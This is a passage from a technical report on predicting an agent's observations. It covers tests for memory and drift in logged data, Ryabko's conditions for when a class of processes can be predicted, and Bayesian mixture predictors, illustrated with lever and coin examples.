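bits, which is less than 38 bits over a million steps. This bound holds for every possible sequence of actions and lights, so it covers the doubling blocks and any learning agent. The actions can be as irregular as they like, because the predictor takes them as given and forecasts only the response. If the response also depends on the present observation, separate counts for each pair of observation and action do the same job.

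This stops working when the response depends on something older. Suppose the wiring delays the effect by one step, so the light depends on the previous action, the one before the latest. If the agent chooses actions by tossing a coin, both counts converge to 0.55, and knowing the latest action doesn't improve the forecast. If the agent repeats each action in long blocks, the counts converge to 0.9 and 0.2 and the forecasts seem excellent, because the latest action and the previous one are nearly always the same. If the agent then goes back to tossing a coin, the log loss of those forecasts is about 0.9 bits a step higher than that of a predictor that uses the previous action. A predictor can therefore pass every test under one policy and fail badly under the next.

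Looking back two steps is enough to predict the delayed lever. For the general case, *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) proposes lengthening the window one step at a time until a statistical test no longer detects that older data matter. The number of counts needed grows quickly with the window's length. Each step at the lever has four possible combinations of action and light, so a ten-step window has about a million possible contents, each needing its own count. Shi and colleagues warn that including too many past measurements makes the resulting policy very noisy.

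With a hidden state, no finite window of history is enough for the best possible forecast, outside special cases. Shi and colleagues explain that past and future observations both depend on the hidden state, so a record from before the window still improves the forecast. Suppose a hidden switch reverses the lever's effect and flips with probability 0.01 at each step. Each earlier action, together with the light that followed it, gives some evidence about the switch's position. Evidence from before the last few flips helps very little, so a window of moderate length predicts almost as well as the full history.

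The worn lever is harder to handle with a fixed window because the chance of a light depends on the total number of pulls. Early pulls count as much as recent ones, and a fixed window eventually drops them. A running total solves the problem, but the designer has to think of including it.

### What stationarity guarantees

If the stream is stationary, a designer needs to assume very little else to get a guarantee. In 1988, B. Ryabko (not Daniil Ryabko) constructed a predictor whose average extra loss goes to zero on every stationary process over a finite set of observations.

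Ryabko's book gives a proof for a predictor of this kind. Let $h_k$ be the expected log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities of the next observation given the last $k$. Stationarity makes these probabilities the same everywhere in the sequence. As $k$ grows, $h_k$ falls towards the long-run loss per step of a forecaster who knows the whole process. So for any tolerance, some finite $k$ brings $h_k$ within that tolerance of the limit. A predictor that combines memories of every length, as a later section describes, will eventually do as well as the forecaster with that $k$.

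The guarantee holds even if one long run isn't typical of the whole process. Suppose a factory wires half its levers backwards, and an agent always pulls the one it is given. The light comes on in 90% of steps with one kind of lever and 20% with the other, although the average over all levers is 55%. The process is stationary but not *ergodic*, which means that averages over one run can differ from averages over many. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, note that such a process is a mixture of ergodic ones, so ergodicity is not vital for prediction.

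However, no bound on the time this takes holds for every stationary process. Suppose someone writes down $N$ random bits and repeats them forever, starting at a random place in the string. For any given string, this is a stationary process. A forecaster who knows the string is unsure only about the starting place, and loses at most $\log_2N$ bits in total. For a predictor that doesn't know the string, the first $N$ bits are equivalent to fair coin tosses, so it loses at least $N$ bits on average over all strings. So for every predictor there is a string on which it loses at least $N-\log_2N$ bits more over the first $N$ steps than the forecaster who knows the string. For $N=1{,}000$ that is 990 bits. For Laplace's much smaller class, the extra loss was less than 10 bits.

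No predictor can be right at every step in the long run, either. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Bailey and B. Ryabko. Their proof uses a hidden counter that always goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 onwards, it either rises by one or falls back to 0, with equal probability. The predictor receives only one bit for each value of the counter. The bit is 0 for the values 0 and 1, and 1 for every even value from 2 upwards. For each odd value from 3 upwards, an adversary who knows the predictor fixes the bit in advance.

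When the counter first reaches a given even value, the forecaster has never seen the bit for the value above it. If the adversary has set that bit to 0, the next observation must be 0, because falling back also gives a 0. If the adversary has set it to 1, the next observation is 1 with probability 1/2. The adversary chooses the bit so that the true probability of a 1 is at least 1/4 away from the forecast. The forecast can vary with the history, so the adversary cannot always succeed. Still, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is off by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

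These errors become very rare. The counter stands at 20 about once in a million steps, so a run of that length contains only about ten such errors, and they barely affect the average. Györfi and colleagues also point out that some predictors converge in a weaker sense, in which the chance of a large error at any given step goes to zero. But a low average error offers little protection if errors do the most harm in rare situations, such as a robot's first step onto ice.

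A good result on one non-stationary stream doesn't guarantee good results on others either. A stationary predictor with enough memory does well on the doubling blocks, but Ryabko reports that no single predictor does well on every process that some stationary predictor predicts well.

### Checks on recorded data

A first test needs only a log of actions and observations. The builder fits three predictors to the earlier part of the log and compares their log loss on the later part. The first predictor uses only past observations, the second uses the latest observation and action, and the third also uses several earlier steps. For the original lever under coin tossing, the losses would be about 0.99, 0.60 and 0.60 bits a step, so the latest action is enough. For the delayed lever, they would be 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, so older actions improve the prediction.

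*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) tests an automatic version of the comparison between short and long memory. A flexible model (a random forest) first predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Two linear models then predict its remaining errors, one of them using two earlier steps as well. The score is the share of the error that the earlier steps remove. Mysore added noise to recorded observations from simulated control tasks, varying how much of it carried over from each step to the next.

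The score rose reliably with the carry-over in only 7 of 16 combinations of task and training method, and it fell in 8. In tasks with few measurements, the random forest had already learned the pattern that the linear models were supposed to find, so a low score is weak evidence that there is no carry-over. A high score is more useful. In a pole-balancing task with incomplete observations, it correctly led to a policy with memory, which recovered all the lost performance. Builders can test whether the check works on their own data by adding a known dependence to a copy and seeing whether the check finds it.

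The test by Shi and colleagues has a firmer statistical basis. It uses the present to predict the next observation with one model and the previous observation with another. If the present observation and action contain everything relevant, the two models' errors should be unrelated. However, the test assumes that the agent chose its actions by a fixed rule throughout the log. Data from a learning agent break this assumption, so the builder should at least split the log wherever the policy changed and test each piece.

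A builder can check for drift by comparing the results of the same action in the same situation at different times. If the light followed 90% of 500 early pulls and 80% of 500 late ones, the gap is more than four standard errors and unlikely to be chance. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal test for more complex problems. Changes in the mix of situations or the agent's behaviour during the log don't trigger it. The test detects changes in the best total reward the agent could still obtain after each action in each state, so it doesn't detect drift that leaves that reward unchanged. It can also locate the most recent change, so that the builder can train on the data after it.

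Li and colleagues applied the method to a study of medical interns in the United States, whose phones prompted them to be more active. People can get used to such prompts and stop responding. In some medical specialties, allowing for change led to policies worth about 100 extra steps per person per day. The method assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant from the past, so the memory checks should come first, because otherwise the effects of past actions, such as wear on a lever, will look like drift.

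To tell wear from corrosion, the builder needs periods in which the agent pulled at different rates. If it always pulled ten times an hour, the number of pulls was proportional to the time elapsed, so no analysis of the log can separate their effects.

These checks cover only the actions in the log. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two situations that look the same to an agent that waits but differ for one that acts. If the agent pulled the lever 10,000 times and never left it alone, its log could pass every test above and still contain no information about what happens without a pull. The builder should therefore count how often each action occurs in each kind of situation, and trust the forecasts only where the counts are large.

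## Choosing a class of processes that can be predicted

Checks on recorded data can suggest that a lever's effect comes a step late or drifts. The builder then has to turn these findings into a class of processes, which can easily be too large for any predictor. *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference* (Ryabko, 2011) proposes a theory for checking whether a given model allows a solution, and much of that theory already exists for sequence prediction.

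### Why the class cannot contain everything

Ryabko uses the following argument to show that no predictor succeeds on every process. For any predictor of a light that is either on or off, the light could do whatever the predictor considered less likely at each step, with ties broken either way. The predictor would then have given every outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so it would lose at least 1 bit at every step. Someone who knew the sequence in advance would lose nothing, so all of this loss counts as error.

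If ties always go to "on", the construction makes the light alternate forever against Laplace's rule. The rule first gives "on" a probability of 1/2, so the light comes on. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the light goes off, which brings the probability back to 1/2. A predictor that uses the previous observation would soon learn this pattern, but the same construction produces another sequence that defeats that predictor, and likewise for every further improvement.

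Forecasting 1/2 every time loses exactly 1 bit a step on every sequence, and the forecast never changes in response to what is observed. It is the only forecast that never loses more than 1 bit a step on average, whatever happens. One bit a step is therefore the lowest loss that can be guaranteed without assuming anything about a light, and a class is worth assuming only if its predictor can guarantee clearly less.

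### Predicting the whole future

Under total variation, the strictest of the error measures introduced earlier, a predictor succeeds on a process if and only if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the process. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that this condition is sufficient, and Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that it is necessary.

Ryabko turned this condition on single processes into a test for classes. Let the distance between two processes be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event before any data arrive. A class is *separable* if it has a countable list of members such that, for every process in the class, the list contains processes as close to it as one likes. A single predictor can succeed on the whole class under total variation exactly when the class is separable.

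A list is enough because the predictor can be a weighted sum of the processes on it, with every weight positive. If the true process gives an event probability 0.1, some process on the list is within 0.05 of the true one and so gives the event at least 0.05. The weighted sum then gives the event a positive probability. The same argument works for any event with positive probability under the true process, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds.

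Conversely, suppose a predictor succeeds on every member of the class. Each member then has a density relative to the predictor, the function giving how many times more likely each sequence is under the member than under the predictor. Step functions with finitely many steps and rational values can approximate any such density. There are only countably many of these step functions, so the class must be separable.

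The class of all biased coins fails this test. Coins with different biases have different long-run shares of heads, so the distance between any two of them is 1, the maximum. The list would therefore have to include every coin, but no countable list can contain every bias between 0 and 1.

If the builder allows only rational biases, the class becomes countable and can be predicted in total variation. But this doesn't help with a coin whose bias is $\pi/10$ (about 0.314). Ryabko proves that the total variation between forecast and truth always converges to either 0 or 1. When a weighted sum of the rational-bias coins is used to predict this coin, it converges to 1, even though the forecasts for the next toss become very accurate.

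### Predicting the next step

If only the next step matters, small errors like these matter little. On the coin with bias $\pi/10$, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.31 loses about 0.00006 extra bits per toss, and closer fractions lose even less. Ryabko proves that, under average KL divergence, a weighted sum of a countable list of processes predicts every member of a class if the list contains approximations to each member with arbitrarily small average extra loss. Coins meet this condition, and so do all stationary processes, for which the list can consist of Markov processes with memories of every finite length and probabilities that are fractions.

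*Merging with a set of probability measures* (Noguchi, 2015) studies a standard between these two, under which the forecasts for the next step must converge to the true probabilities at every step, not just on average. Its exact test uses *conditioning rules*, each of which sorts all possible histories into finitely many groups, for example by the latest observation. A class passes if one countable family of rules works for all its members. For each member and each tolerance, the family must contain a rule such that, from some time on, histories in the same group have next-step probabilities that differ by at most that tolerance.

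All coins pass with a single rule that puts every history in one group, because the next toss doesn't depend on the history. Markov processes of all orders pass with one rule for each length of memory. The class of all stationary processes fails, because the hidden counter described in the previous section prevents any predictor from being right at every step in the long run.

For average KL divergence, Ryabko knows of no comparable exact test. The approximating list is sufficient for a predictor to exist but not necessary, as an example below shows.

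### Counting what the class can fit

A countable list shows that a predictor exists, but not how soon its forecasts become good. Ryabko (2008), in *Some Sufficient Conditions on an Arbitrary Class of Stochastic Processes*, introduced tests that use only the first $n$ observations and can also provide rates of convergence. The simplest takes each possible sequence of length $n$, finds the highest probability that any member of the class $\mathcal C$ gives it, and adds these up:

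$$c_n(\mathcal C)=\sum_{x_1\ldots x_n}\;\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal C}\mu(x_1\ldots x_n).$$

Two coin tosses can produce four sequences. A coin that always lands heads gives two heads probability 1, and a coin that always lands tails does the same for two tails. The two mixed sequences are most likely under a fair coin, which gives each of them 1/4. The sum of these four highest probabilities is 2.5. For a class with only one process the sum is always 1, and it grows as the class fits more sequences well.

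Dividing every term by $c_n$ gives a probability distribution over sequences of length $n$. Every member of the class gives each sequence at most $c_n$ times the probability that this distribution does, so the total extra loss is at most $\log_2c_n$ bits. The distributions for different lengths do not by themselves form a single predictor, but Ryabko combines them into one, which adds about $2\log_2n$ bits to the loss. If $\log_2c_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the average extra loss goes to zero.

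For coins, $c_n$ is at most $n+1$. Over 100 tosses this gives a bound of 6.7 bits, or 0.067 bits a toss, which Laplace's rule achieves without the further loss. The exact value of $c_{100}$ is about 13.2, so the best guarantee for a known length of 100 is 3.7 bits. For the class of all deterministic sequences, each of the $2^n$ sequences of length $n$ gets probability 1 from some member of the class, so $c_n = 2^n$ and the bound is 1 bit a step, no better than forecasting 1/2 forever. The construction at the start of this section shows that no predictor can improve on that bound.

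A class can fail the counting test and still be predictable. One example is the class of all sequences that are all zeros from some point on. There are countably many of them, so a predictor exists even under total variation. But the zeros can start arbitrarily late, so the first $n$ observations can be anything and the sum is again $2^n$. Ryabko concludes that no test based on the first $n$ observations can be exact.

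The same class shows the danger of minimizing worst-case loss separately for each length. For any fixed $n$, forecasting 1/2 at every step gives the best guarantee over the whole class, but it loses 1 bit a step on every sequence. A weighted sum of the sequences loses only a fixed total on each one, although that total varies by sequence.

### A sharper test

The counting test can also be too pessimistic because it ignores how often a member of the class produces the sequence it fits. Suppose a machine prints ones forever, except that with probability $1/k$ it first prints a particular string of $k$ bits. The builder knows neither $k$ nor the string. Every sequence of 1,000 bits has probability at least 1/1,000 under some machine of this kind, so $c_{1000}$ is at least $2^{1000}/1000$ and the bound is at least 990 bits. But a long string rarely appears. A predictor that gives half its weight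 to unbroken ones, and spreads the rest suitably over random strings of every length, loses fewer than 3 bits on average over a run of any length.

*Channel capacity*, a concept from information theory, takes these frequencies into account. Suppose someone picks a process from the class at random, with probabilities $P(\mu)$, and shows the builder $n$ observations from it. The capacity is the largest number of bits that these observations can reveal, on average, about which process it was:

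$$C_n=\sup_P\sum_\mu P(\mu)\,L_n(\mu,\rho_P),\qquad \rho_P=\sum_\mu P(\mu)\,\mu.$$

Here $P$ ranges over all ways of picking from finitely many members, and $L_n$ is the total extra loss defined earlier. Ryabko shows that some predictor has an extra loss of at most about $C_n+2\log_2n$ bits on every member of the class. No predictor can guarantee a total below $C_n$ over the first $n$ steps. If the capacity $C_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, this predictor's average extra loss per step tends to zero on every member, and its guarantee is close to the best possible.

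Stationary processes fail both tests because of the endlessly repeated strings from the previous section. A process that repeats a string of $n$ bits gives that string a probability of at least $1/n$, so the sum is at least $2^n/n$. The capacity also grows in proportion to $n$, since no predictor can guarantee a small loss on all these strings by a given time. Stationary processes can be predicted, but the time this takes depends on the process, and both tests require one time bound for the whole class.

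### Rare surprises instead of stationarity

A class can also be predictable when almost none of its members are stationary. Ryabko's example consists of all deterministic sequences of zeros and ones in which, for every $n$, the first $n$ places contain fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros. The class has uncountably many members, but only the sequence of all ones is stationary.

The predictor gives a zero probability $1/n$ at step $n$, starting from the second step. If no zero appears, its total loss is

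$$\sum_{t=2}^{n}\log_2\frac{t}{t-1}=\log_2n$$

bits. Each zero adds at most another $\log_2n$ bits, and there are fewer than $\sqrt n$ of them, so the total is less than $(\sqrt n+1)\log_2n$. The average loss is at most 0.13 bits a step over 10,000 steps and 0.02 over a million, and it continues to fall towards zero.

No countable list approximates this class. A process that is certain of one sequence gives every other sequence probability zero once they differ, so its loss there is infinite. Separability is therefore not necessary for prediction under average KL divergence. The counting test does succeed here, because few sequences have so few zeros. It and the approximating list thus detect different predictable classes:

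| Class | Predictor under total variation | Approximating list for average loss | Counting test | Predictor for average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins | No | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| Only zeros from some point on | Yes | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| Fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros | No | No | Pass | Yes |
| Stationary processes | No | Yes | Fail | Yes |
| All deterministic sequences | No | No | Fail | No |

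The predictor with probability $1/n$ never learns when the next zero will come. It does well only because zeros are rare.

### From response rules to processes

These tests apply to processes, but someone building an agent usually starts with a set of possible *response rules*. Each rule gives the probability of the next observation after every history and action. The product formula at the beginning of the report combines each rule with the agent's policy into exactly one process. A countable set of rules and one fixed policy therefore give a countable class, which is predictable even under total variation.

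A fixed policy can still change the agent's behavior over time. A learning algorithm, for example, is one fixed policy, because it determines the probability of each action from the history. The agent can therefore explore, change its habits and make its observations arbitrarily non-stationary without enlarging the class. This makes Ryabko's argument that explorers need predictors for whole classes less discouraging than it may sound. However, the guarantee covers only the actions that the policy takes.

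The class grows if the builder doesn't know the policy. If every schedule of pulling the lever is possible, the class contains every deterministic sequence of actions, and no predictor can forecast all of them. But the builder usually only needs to forecast each observation once the action is known, not the actions themselves.

Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) extended the counting test to such problems in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*. Their predictor receives some information before each forecast, which can be the agent's latest action. A plan fixes the next action after every possible run of observations. For each plan, the test finds the highest probability that any rule in the class gives each sequence of observations when the actions follow the plan, and adds up these probabilities. The logarithm of the largest sum over all plans is exactly the smallest extra loss, compared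 with the best rule in the class, that a predictor can guarantee for every sequence of actions and observations.

For a finite class, Liu and colleagues show that this loss is at most the logarithm of the number of rules. With a thousand rules, the total loss is at most 10 bits, however the agent behaves.

In some classes, the agent's own behaviour determines whether prediction is possible. Noguchi gives an example from repeated games, in which a player chooses left or right in every round. Suppose that if the player opens with ten rights, every opponent in a class chooses each move from then on by tossing a fair coin, but otherwise the opponents can do anything. A player who opens with ten rights can then assign the correct probabilities to any opponent's moves, 1/2 each. If the player instead switches to left after five rounds and stays there, no predictor works for the whole class.

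Noguchi also shows how to avoid this dependence. One predictor works for every way of playing if a countable family of conditioning rules covers the response rules after all histories, not just those a particular player produces. This condition holds for Markov responses of every order and for responses from *finite automata*, machines with finitely many internal states in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next response.

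Noguchi's condition also covers the worn lever, whose chance of producing a light can't be determined from any fixed window of history. After $m$ pulls, that chance is $0.9\times0.999^m$, which falls below 0.01 after about 4,500 pulls. A counter of pulls that stops there has finitely many states and determines the chance to within 0.01 at every step. Smaller tolerances only need a longer counter.

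### What realistic classes cost

The realistic class with the smallest guaranteed loss contains responses that depend on a fixed window of recent steps. For a smooth class with $k$ unknown numbers, *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) gives the best guaranteed loss as about $\frac k2\log_2n$ bits over $n$ steps. Over a million steps, each unknown probability adds about 10 bits to this loss. If the light depends only on the latest action, there are two unknown probabilities, which add about 20 bits.

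If the light may also depend on the actions and lights of the previous three steps, there are 128 probabilities. The extra loss from learning them rises to about 1,300 bits, which is still only 0.0013 bits per step. With ten previous steps, there would be about two million probabilities, more than the number of observations. The formula would then no longer apply, and most of the counts would stay near zero.

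Responses that switch at unknown times lead to greater prediction loss. Suppose a light behaves like a coin whose bias can change, on average, at most once every 100 steps. Ryabko gives the extra loss for such a class as $\alpha(1-\frac12\log_2\alpha)$ bits per step, where $\alpha$ is the frequency of changes. For $\alpha=0.01$ this is 0.043 bits per step, but that includes only the loss from learning the new bias after each change. Not knowing when the changes occur adds further loss.

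For example, a light that stays on or off between changes, with one change per 100 steps, can produce about $2^{0.081n}$ different sequences of length $n$. The probabilities a predictor assigns to these sequences cannot add up to more than 1, so its log loss is at least about 0.081 bits per step on at least one of them. A predictor that spreads its weight over all possible times of change can guarantee a loss of at most about 0.124 bits per step. The lowest loss that any predictor can guarantee is therefore between about 0.081 and 0.124 bits per step.

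This loss never disappears, so the class fails every test above. The loss is still far below the 1 bit per step that a predictor assuming nothing would lose, and it goes to zero if changes become ever rarer. But the responses between changes must be simple. Ryabko points out that if each stretch between changes can have any finite memory, the sequence may become completely unpredictable.

The largest class that builders commonly consider contains all computable response rules, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so a predictor for this class exists. If it weights the rules so that each extra bit in a rule's program halves the weight, its total log loss exceeds that of a rule with a 1,000-bit program by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the run.

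But no computer can run a predictor that succeeds on this whole class. If one could, a program could calculate the predictor's probabilities to any accuracy and use them to choose the less likely outcome at each step. The resulting sequence, which defeats the predictor, would then be computable and belong to the class.

A smaller class avoids this problem. *Primitive recursive* programs always finish because the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) constructs a predictor that competes with every primitive recursive one on binary sequences. The paper counts wrong guesses instead of measuring log loss, and proves the predictor optimal for stationary ergodic processes and for some non-stationary sequences that interleave several sources. The predictor itself must lie outside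 the primitive recursive class, because otherwise the same construction would defeat it.

A builder who is unsure which class to use should usually choose the larger one, provided the predictor remains computable. Doubling a finite list of rules adds at most 1 bit to the total loss, while leaving out the true rule can add a fixed amount of loss at every step, as the next section explains. Longer windows are the main exception, because in the lever example each extra step in the window multiplies the number of unknown probabilities by four.

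## Building one predictor for the whole class

When a class passes one of these tests, some predictor works for all of it, but the builder still has to construct one. The usual method is to average the forecasts of many candidate processes, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far.

### Averaging the members

A *mixture predictor* is a weighted sum of countably many processes $\mu_1,\mu_2,\ldots$, its *members*:

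$$\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)=\sum_k w_k\,\mu_k(x_1\ldots x_n).$$

The starting weights $w_k$ are positive and add up to 1. Statisticians call such a predictor Bayesian and the starting weights its prior. Its forecast for the next observation is an average of the members' forecasts, in which member $k$ has the current weight

$$w_k(x_1\ldots x_n)=\frac{w_k\,\mu_k(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)}.$$

After each new observation, the predictor multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the observation, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

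The mixture's main guarantee follows from this formula in one line. Dividing both sides by $w_k$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{\mu_k(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\rho(x_1\ldots x_n)}=\log_2\frac{w_k(x_1\ldots x_n)}{w_k}\le\log_2\frac1{w_k}.$$

The left side is the mixture's total extra log loss compared with member $k$. The inequality holds because no weight can exceed 1. A member that starts with weight 1/1,000 can therefore never get more than 10 bits ahead of the mixture, however long the run is. This bound does not depend on the process that generates the data.

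For an agent, the members are response rules, which forecast each observation from the history and the latest action. Suppose the builder considers two rules for the lever. Under rule A, the light comes on with probability 0.9 after a pull and 0.2 otherwise. Under rule B, it comes on with probability 0.55 whatever the agent does. Both start with weight 1/2, and the agent alternates between pulling and resting:

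| History so far | Weight of rule A | Forecast of light if the agent pulls | Forecast of light if it rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pull, light | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Then rest, dark | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Then pull, light | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Then rest, dark | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Rule A gives these four observations a joint probability of $0.9\cdot0.8\cdot0.9\cdot0.8=0.518$, rule B gives them 0.061, and the mixture gives them the average, 0.290. The mixture's total log loss is therefore 0.84 bits higher than rule A's, and the guarantee limits this difference to 1 bit however many observations follow.

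The agent's policy does not affect this calculation, because it contributes the same factors to the product formula for a history under every rule, and those factors cancel. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) states this for Bayesian agents in general, provided that the policy gives every action in the history a positive probability. A mixture of response rules is also a response rule, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) notes, so an agent can plan with the mixture as it would with a single rule.

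### What a few bits are worth

A bound on total log loss also limits how often the forecasts can be far off. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, proves that if the true process is in the class, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and he bounds the expected sum of their squared errors. With 1,000 equally weighted members and binary observations, the bound is $\frac12\ln1000$, or about 3.5. The forecast is then off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 345 steps on average, even in an endless run.

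Hutter also bounds the cost of decisions based on the forecasts, as long as the decisions do not affect what happens next. In his example, someone chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses every morning. The umbrella costs 0.3 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a rainy one, and the sunglasses cost 0 and 1, so the umbrella is the better choice if the probability of rain is above 1/4. If someone who knows the true probabilities pays $L$ in total, someone who relies on the mixture pays at most

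$$H+\sqrt{4LH+H^2}$$

more on average, where $H=\ln(1/w)$ and $w$ is the starting weight of the true process. Suppose that $w$ is 1/1,000 and that the informed person pays 1,000 over 10,000 days. The other person then pays at most 173 more. Over a million days at the same average cost, the difference is at most about 1,670, or less than 0.002 a day.

Leaving out the true rule adds much more loss. Suppose rule A is true but the builder included only rule B. If the agent pulls half the time, rule B loses 0.40 bits more per step than rule A, or about 400 bits more over 1,000 steps. If the builder had included rule A with a weight of only 1/1,000, the mixture would have lost at most 10 bits more than rule A.

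### A list that covers every coin

A mixture can also predict processes that are not among its members, which is how a countable list can serve an uncountable class. Suppose the true coin lands heads with probability $p$ and the mixture includes a coin with probability $q$. On average, the $q$-coin loses

$$h(p,q)=p\log_2\frac pq+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

extra bits per toss, and the mixture loses at most $\log_2(1/w_q)$ bits more than that coin in total. The mixture's average extra loss therefore satisfies

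$$\frac1nL_n(\mu_p,\rho)\le\frac1n\log_2\frac1{w_q}+h(p,q).$$

If the mixture includes every rational bias, then for any given tolerance, some $q$ makes $h(p,q)$ smaller than that tolerance. The other term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so for every coin, the average extra loss eventually falls below any given tolerance.

The bound through each member shows how this works over time. Suppose the builder divides half the weight equally among the nine one-digit decimals from 0.1 to 0.9, a quarter among the 99 two-digit decimals, an eighth among the 999 three-digit ones, and so on. For a coin with bias $\pi/10$, the bounds on the total extra loss, in bits, are:

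| Member | Starting weight, at least | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 1,000,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1/18 | 4.9 | 11.0 | 687 |
| 0.31 | 1/396 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 67 |
| 0.314 | 1/7,992 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

All these bounds hold at once, so the smallest one in each column applies. Rough approximations give the smallest bound at first because they have large starting weights, and finer ones do so as the run gets longer. The general bound for Laplace's rule would be about 10, 13 and 20 bits.

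### Mixing over lengths of memory

B. Ryabko's 1988 predictor for stationary processes applies the same idea to memory length, mixing one member for every $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, for example with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Member $k$ counts what has followed each possible run of $k$ observations and forecasts by applying a Laplace-type rule to the counts for the most recent run. Member 0 is Laplace's rule itself.

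Suppose a light repeats the pattern off, off, off, on, starting at a random place in the pattern. Laplace's rule comes to predict "on" with probability of about 1/4 and loses 84 bits over the first 100 steps. Three observations are enough to identify the current place in the pattern. Over the same 100 steps, the member with memory 3 loses 3 bits on the first three steps and about 19 while filling its counts, for a total of about 22. Its starting weight is 1/16, so the mixture loses at most 4 bits more than that member, or about 26. Over 1,000 steps the mixture loses at most 39 bits, compared with about 816 for Laplace's rule.

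In general, let $h_k$ be the loss defined earlier for a memory of $k$ observations, and let $h_\infty$ be its limit as $k$ grows. For binary observations, the mixture's average extra loss is at most

$$\frac1n\Bigl(\log_2\frac1{w_k}+k+2^k\log_2(n+1)\Bigr)+(h_k-h_\infty)$$

for every $k$. The expression in large brackets is the cost of finding the right member and filling its counts. Divided by $n$, it goes to zero for any fixed $k$. The last term is the cost of ignoring older observations, and a large enough $k$ makes it as small as one likes. The average extra loss therefore goes to zero on every stationary process, including those for which no finite memory is quite enough.

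An agent's counts would include recent actions as well as observations. A builder who does not know whether a lever works immediately or one step late can mix a predictor that uses only the latest action with one that uses the latest two. With equal weights, the mixture's total loss is at most 1 bit more than the better predictor's.

### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging over all computable probability distributions, with lower weights for more complex ones. In Hutter's version, the weight of a process is proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of its shortest program. This gives the bound of about $K$ bits mentioned earlier. The mixture also predicts every coin, including those whose bias no program can calculate, by the same argument as for the rational biases.

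No program can compute this mixture exactly, for the reason given earlier, but a program can approximate it from below by producing rising estimates that converge to the probability of a given sequence. In general, nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes the same property for the version with actions. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, uses that version as its predictor and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward under the mixture.

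Ryabko also cautions that Solomonoff's mixture settles the problem of prediction only for someone who believes that all probabilities in the world are computable.

### If any predictor works, a mixture works

Coins and Markov processes have numerical parameters, and computable processes have programs, so it is easy to see which members to list. A class in general may have no such structure, and a predictor for it might not be a mixture. In the 2010 paper, Ryabko proves that if some predictor succeeds on every process in a class, then so does some mixture of countably many processes from that class. This holds for both total variation and average KL divergence, with no other assumption about the class. The mixture succeeds on every process, whereas results about Bayesian predictors for such large classes often allow exceptions, as long as the prior gives them probability zero.

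The theorem is surprising for the class of sequences with fewer than $\sqrt n$ zeros in the first $n$ places. The predictor described earlier for this class is not built from its members, and no countable list of members approximates the rest. But for any given length there are only finitely many possible beginnings, so the builder can choose one member for each. At length 10,000 there are at most about $2^{797}$ beginnings, so equal weights add at most 797 bits to the loss. Doing this for every length, and giving length $n$ a share of the weight proportional to $1/n^2$, adds another 27 bits. The total is about 0.08 bits per step, and it falls as the sequence gets longer.

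Listing every beginning would be too expensive for most classes. Ryabko's proof for average KL divergence therefore selects members more carefully, with the help of the predictor $\rho$ that is known to succeed:

1. Fix a length $n$. For each process $\mu$ in the class, collect the sequences of length $n$ to which $\mu$ gives at least $1/n$ of the probability that $\rho$ gives them. Data from $\mu$ fall outside its collection with probability at most $1/n$.
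2. Choose the process whose collection has the highest probability under $\rho$. Then choose the one that adds the most probability to what is already covered, and continue in this way. These additions do not overlap and never increase, so the $j$-th is at most $1/j$.
3. Give the $j$-th chosen process a weight proportional to $1/j^2$. On the sequences that it covers, the resulting mixture loses at most about $\log_2n+2\log_2j$ bits more than $\rho$.
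4. Take any process $\mu$ in the class, whether chosen or not. After $j$ choices, the uncovered part of its collection has probability at most about $1/j$ under $\rho$, since otherwise $\mu$ would have been the next choice. If data from $\mu$ often fell in that part, $\rho$ would often lose about $\log_2j$ bits there. But $\rho$ has a small total loss on $\mu$, so for a suitable $j$ this can happen only rarely.
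5. Repeat the procedure for every $n$ and add up the mixtures with weights proportional to $1/n^2$. A small share of the weight goes to further members that limit the loss on the rare uncovered sequences.

There are countably many lengths and finitely many choices for each, so the list is countable. In step 4, $\log_2j$ must grow faster than $\rho$'s total loss on $\mu$ but more slowly than $n$. This is possible because $\rho$'s average loss goes to zero.

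The proof for total variation is simpler because it uses whole infinite sequences instead of treating each length separately. The same greedy selection adds processes until they cover everything that has positive probability under any process in the class.

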